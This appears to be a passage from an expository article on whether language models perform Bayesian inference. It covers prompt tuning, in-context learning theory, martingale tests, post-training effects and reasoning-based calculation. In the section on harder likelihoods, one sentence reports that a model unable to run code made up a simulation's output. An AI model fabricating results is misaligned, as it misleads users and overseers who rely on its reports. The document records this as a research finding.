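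Results on real temperature data from central Europe were mixed. When the training data covered all of 2019, adding two related datasets lowered the log loss for 2020 from −2.00 to −2.31 (log loss can be negative for continuous quantities). When the training data covered only the first half of 2019 and the test data covered the second half, adding them raised the log loss from −0.39 to 7.13. Related datasets help only if the network has learned during training how to use them correctly.

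### Prompts and weights

A prompt is also extra context, so it conditions a Bayesian predictor's forecast on more data. In their work on prompt tuning, Genewein and colleagues use this to determine when a prompt can adapt a pretrained predictor to a new target and when the weights have to change. If the target is a single task with positive probability under the pretraining prior, a suitable prompt always exists, because enough data typical of that task will concentrate the posterior on it.

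Suppose the predictor was pretrained on coins with uniformly distributed biases, and the target coin lands heads 20 per cent of the time. After a prompt of one head and five tails, the predictor gives heads a probability of 0.25, and one more head would raise this to 0.33. After a prompt with 199 heads in 998 flips, it gives 0.2, and one more head would change this by less than 0.001.

No prompt can adapt this predictor to the box with equal numbers of 0.2 and 0.8 coins. After h heads and t tails, the posterior density is proportional to θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ, which never has two peaks, while the target distribution has one at 0.2 and one at 0.8. Without a prompt, the predictor's early forecasts are nearly right, but a long run of heads pushes them well above 0.8, the highest bias in the box. The same argument applies to any log-concave prior and likelihood, because their posterior has only one peak.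 A prompt also cannot elicit behaviour unlike anything in pretraining.

Genewein and colleagues tested this on a one-layer transformer and an LSTM. They tried all 64 prompts of six coin flips, and also soft prompts, which are six vectors found by gradient descent that need not correspond to real flips. For the single coin, the best prompt of real flips fell short of the optimum, but soft prompts fed in at the embedding layer reached it. These soft prompts can put the network into an internal state that no sequence of six flips can produce.

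For the two-coin box, soft prompts helped but did not reach the optimum, even with 25 vectors. Training all the weights reached it, as did LoRA, which uses fewer resources by training only a small correction added to the transformer's weight matrices. Both methods continued to work on sequences longer than the 50 flips used for tuning.

The Bayesian argument does not strictly cover soft prompts, because no sequence of flips corresponds to them. With soft prompts, even an untrained transformer predicted random coins almost as well as Laplace's rule, although its accuracy fell quickly on sequences longer than those used to tune the prompts. The failure on the two-coin box is therefore proven only for real flips, while the evidence for soft prompts is experimental.

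The limit also depends on the pretraining prior. A predictor pretrained on a box of coins with biases of 1/3 and 2/3 still gives weight to both biases after any prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails. A Solomonoff predictor, which averages over all programs, can approximate any computable target after a suitable prompt, but the prompt may have to be very long. Whether a short one would be enough is an open problem. Changing the weights avoids these limits but also alters the predictor's behaviour on its original tasks, so a user who still needs the original behaviour has to keep a copy of the old weights.

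## Is in-context learning in large language models Bayesian inference?

In-context learning in large language models is only roughly Bayesian. Given examples in a prompt, the models usually move their forecasts in the direction Bayes' rule requires, but often by the wrong amount, and the wording of the evidence can change how much weight they give it. Recent models that reason in writing before answering get much closer to exact Bayesian results when the prompt supplies a prior and a likelihood, because they carry out the calculation step by step.

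### From episodes to documents

The networks in earlier sections trained on episodes that researchers designed, whereas a language model trains on text, for which nobody has written down a task prior. But every document has hidden properties that persist from one sentence to the next, such as its topic, language and author's habits. A model that infers from the first lines that a recipe is British will better predict whether the oven temperature is in Celsius. Pretraining minimises log loss on the next token (a word or part of a word), so it rewards inferring these properties, just as training on many coins rewards inferring the current coin's bias.

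This does not yet explain in-context learning, because a prompt is not a typical document. A prompt with three rated film reviews and an unrated fourth jumps between unrelated texts, which ordinary prose rarely does. Xie, Raghunathan, Liang and Ma studied this problem in *An Explanation of In-Context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). In their theory, each document has a hidden concept θ, which sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model. A prompt consists of n independent examples from one concept, θ*, separated by delimiters. The jumps at the delimiters are improbable under every concept, including θ*.

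Consider a predictor that matches the pretraining distribution exactly. After n examples, its log odds for the right concept against a rival θ are roughly

log (P(θ*) / P(θ)) + n(D − J)

where D is the average evidence for θ* in one example, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and J is the amount by which each unnatural join favours the rival. If D is 0.5 nats and J is 0.2, ten examples multiply the odds for the right concept by e³, or about 20. If J were 0.6, every further example would make the wrong concept more probable. Xie and colleagues put an upper limit on J and prove that, if D exceeds this limit for every rival, the predictor's most probable answer becomes the optimal one as n grows. Longer examples should help, since they raise D but add no joins.

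Falck and colleagues point out that this predictor uses the wrong likelihood for a prompt, because it does not treat the examples as independent. The other assumptions make it behave much like a predictor that treats them as independent.

Xie and colleagues tested the theory by training transformers and LSTMs on artificial documents from a mixture of hidden Markov models. Both learned in context, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when all training documents shared one concept, which left nothing to infer, and when the prompt's concept was missing from the training mixture. The regression networks described earlier did generalise to new tasks, but only after training on a long enough list of tasks. These results support the theory for data built to fit it. For real text, we don't know the concepts or the sizes of D and J.

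In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Stephanie Chan and colleagues tested which properties of the training data lead to in-context learning. They trained networks on sequences of labelled character images, similar to those Singh and colleagues later used to study how in-context learning fades. Transformers learned from the context when the same class appeared several times within a sequence, when there were many rare classes, and when a class did not always have the same label. Text has similar properties. An unusual surname may appear twenty times in one article and never again, so a model gains more by reading it from the context than by storing it in its weights.

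When all classes were equally common, networks that learned well from context tended to store less in their weights. They did both when class frequencies followed Zipf's law, as word frequencies roughly do. Under this law, the tenth most common class appears a tenth as often as the most common one. Recurrent networks did not learn in context on these data, although they had done so on the artificial documents of Xie and colleagues.

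### Coins, Gaussian draws and patients

Falck and colleagues tested whether language models, up to GPT-4, have the martingale property, which requires a model's forecast to stay the same on average as it generates more data and conditions on them. Their prompts described coin flips as independent tosses with an unknown probability and listed, for example, 50 results. The model then continued the list, usually 200 times per condition. They compared the share of ones in the first and second halves of the continuations, and tested whether a generated flip was as closely related to distant flips as to near ones. For comparison, they ran both checks on an exact Bayesian model with a uniform prior.

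Most models stayed within the Bayesian range when they generated 25 flips, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Failures were more common with 100 generated flips. The seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models also generated 1,000 flips after seeing 100, and their forecasts drifted steadily towards one.

The failures were clearer with Gaussian data. The prompt listed 100 draws from a normal distribution and gave its variance as one. When the true mean was −1, every model except GPT-3.5 failed the checks. GPT-3.5 passed, but its own draws had a variance of only 0.71. A Bayesian who knows that the variance is one would forecast a variance of at least one, because uncertainty about the mean adds to it. In a third experiment, each patient had a fever or not, and the chance of a disease was 70 per cent with a fever and 30 per cent without. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated from the Bayesian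 reference.

Falck and colleagues concluded that these results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning in language models is Bayesian.

### Does a failed test rule out Bayesian inference?

Bayesian predictions must satisfy the martingale property when the data are exchangeable, but text is not exchangeable. A list of zeros and ones on a web page may come from a person who alternates too often or from a faulty program, and may stop being a list of flips at any point. Suppose an ideal predictor of text gives each further flip a 1 per cent chance of starting an endless run of ones, and otherwise treats the flip as fair. It then predicts a one with probability 0.505 for the next flip and 0.82 for the hundredth. Because these probabilities differ, the predictor would fail a test of the martingale property even though it applies Bayes' rule exactly to its own prior over texts.

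Falck and colleagues preferred short continuations for a similar reason. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of abandoning the coin task at each step, it will do so in 22 per cent of 25-flip continuations and 63 per cent of 100-flip continuations. The failures on long lists of coin flips are therefore weak evidence against Bayesian inference.

Because the prompt describes the tosses as independent, a user who wants a forecast about a coin can fairly expect a model to treat them as exchangeable. The tests show that these models did not reliably do so. They are still coherent predictors of text, because multiplying a model's next-token forecasts gives a probability for every possible text, and continuing a prompt means conditioning on that prompt. If any distribution over texts may serve as the prior, no experiment can show that a language model isn't Bayesian.

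As with the networks trained on finite lists of tasks, a test has to restrict the prior. Falck and colleagues did this in a third check, which measured how uncertain the models were about the coin's bias. Under any reasonable prior over biases, this uncertainty shrinks as one over the square root of the number of flips. GPT-3.5 was too certain after a few flips and too uncertain after many. Only a strong prior near the true bias could explain the early certainty, but that prior would also have kept the uncertainty low later, so no fixed prior over coins fits both results. This is better evidence against Bayesian inference than the drift in long lists.

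### Coin flips and discounted evidence

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, were more favourable to the Bayesian account. They read the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" directly from open models, mostly of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads. Models without instruction tuning gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80 per cent whatever the prompt said about the coin's bias. Showing the models example flips worked much better than describing the bias. Three flips improved the forecasts considerably, though even 100 did not bring them fully into line with the true bias. In a family of models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, larger ones were no better at using the examples.

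Gupta and colleagues also changed the coin's bias from 0.75 to 0.25 after 50 flips. Standard updating for a coin with a fixed bias did not fit the models' forecasts, but a modified rule fitted some of them almost perfectly. The rule keeps a count of heads, a, and a count of tails, b. At each flip it multiplies both counts by γ, then adds one to the count for the new result. The forecast probability of heads is a/(a + b). Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, but with γ = 0.9 the counts never add up to much more than ten, however many flips there are, so the forecast for a fair coin keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.11.

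A predictor that follows this rule has the martingale property for any value of γ, like the earlier forecaster that moves halfway towards each result. It would pass both of Falck and colleagues' checks for drift and fail only the check on uncertainty, because after enough flips, further flips no longer make it more certain. A pass on short continuations is therefore also weak evidence, in this case for Bayesian inference.

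Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the deviations to poor priors rather than faulty updating. The experiment with the changing coin cannot settle this, because discounting old flips is sensible when the bias may change. The networks that Genewein and colleagues trained on switching sources did something similar and were close to optimal. The same discounting would be an updating error if the coin's bias were fixed.

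In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave seven instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, 100 coin flips one at a time. The models' forecasts for coins with biases of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 moved apart as the flips accumulated, more clearly in larger models. Small models' forecasts often stayed too close to 0.5, while those of larger models often approached 0 or 1 when the Bayesian forecast remained moderate.

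The wording of the question may account for part of this overconfidence. Samanta and colleagues asked the models to predict the next flip and took the probability of each answer option as the forecast. If a model has learned to give the answer most likely to be correct, it could assign that answer a probability near one without overestimating the coin's bias.

Another of their tests measured inference and prediction separately. The models saw 50 film ratings from a user who belonged to one of four types, then predicted the user's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this did not reliably improve their predictions of the rating. The Bayesian reference had an advantage because it used the full distribution of each type's ratings, while the models received only averages.

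### Beliefs about a fixed question

For a single question with a definite answer, such as who will win an election, exchangeability does not matter. A Bayesian's expected future belief always equals the current belief. If someone who is 80 per cent confident can predict that further thought will make them 85 per cent confident, they should be 85 per cent confident already.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use this fact to test written reasoning. They compare the belief a model expresses at the start with the one it expresses at the end, and fit the line

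change in belief = M × initial belief + constant

Suppose the average change in a model's belief after reasoning is M times its initial belief plus a constant. For a Bayesian, M is zero. If M is 0.1 and the constant is −0.05, an initial belief of 0.8 rises to 0.83 on average and one of 0.2 falls to 0.17, so reasoning strengthens the model's initial view. He et al. found this pattern widely in event forecasting, debates about values and judgements of academic papers, in models including GPT-4o. Higher values of M also went with less accurate forecasts.

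He and colleagues use another language model as a judge, which reads the text and estimates how strong each belief is. Random errors in the judge's initial estimates can't explain the positive scores, because an estimate that is too high tends to be followed by a lower one, which would push M below zero. But a judge that mistakes long arguments for strong beliefs could produce positive scores. Their results were consistent across several judges, though all of them might share this bias.

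Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had a model answer the same multiple-choice question many times in one context, with each answer added to the input for the next. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the average forecast drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilised. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model has a coherent belief but reaches it only after several answers.

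The accuracy figures count against that reading. On a test of common sense, the model got 78 per cent of questions right when asked once, but only 50 per cent when the researchers used the frequencies of its repeated answers. Putting five separately generated answers into the prompt first restored accuracy to 78 per cent. Stability can also arise without any belief about the question. A program that repeats a randomly chosen earlier answer has the martingale property exactly, even though it never uses the question.

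Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned the model so that its early forecasts matched its later ones, which greatly reduced the drift. Fine-tuning combined with the five answers in the prompt lowered the average gap between confidence and accuracy on the same test from 0.107 to 0.067. They note that reducing the drift did not always improve calibration, because a coherent forecast can still be wrong.

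### The same evidence in two forms

A list of 64 flips and the sentence "35 heads and 29 tails in 64 flips" are the same evidence about a coin. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave nine open models one form or the other, added 16 new flips, and measured how far the answer moved. Let a be the effect of the old proportion of heads on the final answer, S the effect of the new proportion, and m the number of new flips. The old evidence is then worth

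w = m × a/S

new flips. For a Bayesian with a uniform prior, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so w is exactly 64. The table gives the results for the five largest of the nine models other than Gemma 3, with two questions that should have the same answer.

| Model | List, heads expected in 100 flips | Summary, same question | List, chance of heads next | Summary, same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
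| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Across all nine models, 64 flips counted as 20 to 53 flips when listed and as 9 to 151 when summarised, and the largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. A single prior over biases cannot explain the differences between the two forms, because under one prior the flips would count equally in both. This result also does not depend on the argument about exchangeability, at least for a user who wants a forecast about the coin.

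How a model is asked for a forecast affects its answer even before any new flips arrive. When Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters continued a list of flips, its forecasts followed the proportion of heads in the list with a slope of 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the prompt stated a probability instead, the slope was only 0.01. When asked in words how many heads to expect in 100 flips, the model followed the stated probability and largely ignored the list. Gupta and colleagues used next-token probabilities, which may help explain why stating a bias had so little effect in their experiments.

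Li and colleagues propose that the models re-estimate the weight of the evidence from the text each time they answer, rather than storing a count of it. This proposal fits the results, but the experiments mostly measure behaviour and do not identify a mechanism.

### What post-training changes

Most models people use are trained further after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning still minimises log loss, but on chosen example answers instead of general text. Reinforcement learning maximises a reward, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. The argument that pretraining produces Bayesian forecasts does not apply to either kind of training.

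For reinforcement learning, we can calculate the effect. Let π₀(y) be the earlier model's probability of answer y, r(y) the expected reward and β the strength of the penalty. Fan derives the best possible policy, which is

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a pretrained model gives heads its correct probability of 0.68, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. The expected rewards are 0.68 for heads and 0.32 for tails. With β = 0.1, the odds of heads rise from 2.1 to 78, and the model now answers heads 99 per cent of the time. Fan calls this formula a generalised Bayesian update, with the earlier model as the prior and the reward in place of the log-likelihood. The output is nevertheless no longer a forecast of the coin. A different reward would avoid the problem. If the model had to state a probability and its reward were minus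 the log loss, 0.68 would be the best answer.

Experiments show changes in the direction this example suggests. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measures the distance between a target distribution and the outputs of OLMo 2, an open model whose full training pipeline is public, after each stage of training. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance was 0.236 after pretraining, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after training on preferences between answers, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The pretrained models were already unreliable samplers before post-training made them worse.

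*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that instruction tuning generally improves scores on capability benchmarks but makes models worse at adapting to examples in the prompt when the task is to match a particular person or distribution. According to *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), this loss grows with the intensity of the training. Falck and colleagues had already noticed that GPT-3.5 followed the martingale property less closely than the largest GPT-3, a similar model without instruction tuning.

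Instruction tuning also had a positive effect in Gupta and colleagues' experiments, where tuned models responded better to a stated bias, especially when the coin always landed on the same side.

### Training models to update like Bayesians

Further training can move a model towards Bayesian forecasts as well as away from them. Falck and colleagues fine-tuned a small GPT-3 model on 10,000 sequences of coin flips with uniformly distributed biases, similar to the data used to train the coin networks in earlier sections. The model then followed the martingale property more closely, but still failed some checks.

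Linlu Qiu and colleagues developed a more demanding task. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a user and then learns which one the user preferred, so it can infer how much the user cares about price, duration, number of stops and departure time. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on the recommendations of an exact Bayesian assistant, and another on the flights that users preferred.

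*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared these copies, mainly for Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The copy trained on the assistant's recommendations agreed with the assistant 84 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the copy trained on users' choices. The original model's agreement rate was close to the one third expected by chance.

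The Bayesian assistant's guesses are better training data than the right answers because the users' choices are noisy and the training data are limited. With unlimited training on the users' choices, the model would also learn Bayesian forecasts of those choices, by the theorem from earlier. If the three flights have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 given the earlier rounds, half of the users' choices will differ from the most likely one, while the assistant always recommends the same flight. The score also favours the copy trained on the assistant. The assistant picks the flight with the highest expected value to the user, which may not be the user's most likely favourite.

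The two copies also made different kinds of mistakes. When the copy trained on the assistant was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52 per cent to the assistant's second choice and 17 per cent to its last. The figures for the copy trained on users' choices were 48 and 26 per cent. Simple probes recovered the assistant's beliefs about the user more accurately from the activations of the copy trained on the assistant. Transferring those beliefs into the other copy gave it part of the advantage, so the beliefs do affect the recommendations. Both copies were more decisive than the assistant, as we would expect from training on single recommendations, because log loss then rewards certainty about the assistant's choice even where the assistant was uncertain. All these tests use the flight task, so they do not show whether the model now updates like a Bayesian on other tasks.

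### Writing out the calculation

Written reasoning changes the results more than model size does. When Li and colleagues let three of the Qwen models reason before answering, the models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. The 64 old flips then counted as 58 to 67 flips, whether the prompt listed or summarised them. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, although reasoning in Claude Opus 5.5 cannot be switched off. GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55 to 73 per cent of the weight it gave the list.

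Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested harder problems. In their ProteinWorld task, a model has to identify which of eight invented protein classes a sample belongs to. It chooses experiments, sees noisy results, and reports a probability for each class. The prompt contains the prior and every distribution needed for the likelihood. Without reasoning, all five open models had large errors, and the probability they gave the correct class was on average more than 30 percentage points lower than that given by an exact Bayesian that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the three newer models came close to the exact posterior, and Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters identified the class as well as the exact Bayesian did. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

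In a harder version of the task, the likelihood contains an integral with no closed-form solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation, but when it could not run code, it made up the output or used a crude approximation. When it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation, and its error fell almost to zero.

This is Bayesian inference without amortisation, because a reasoning model has to repeat the inference for every dataset. Filbry and colleagues found that models often used thousands of tokens rechecking a correct answer. Pretraining and post-training have taught the model how to do the calculation.

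The result of such a calculation also lasts only as long as the context. Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring above 90 or above 95 per cent, and checked whether the answers obeyed the basic rules of probability. In separate chats, the models broke the rules in more than half of cases for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10 per cent of cases and Gemma 4 in one of 30 cases.

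In ProteinWorld, the model also doesn't have to choose a prior and a likelihood, which is the hardest part of most real problems. In Filbry and colleagues' version of Twenty Questions, the models had to supply their own hypotheses and judge how well each answer fitted them. Reasoning helped there too, but even Gemma 4's beliefs stayed mostly consistent with its own likelihoods for no more than ten questions.
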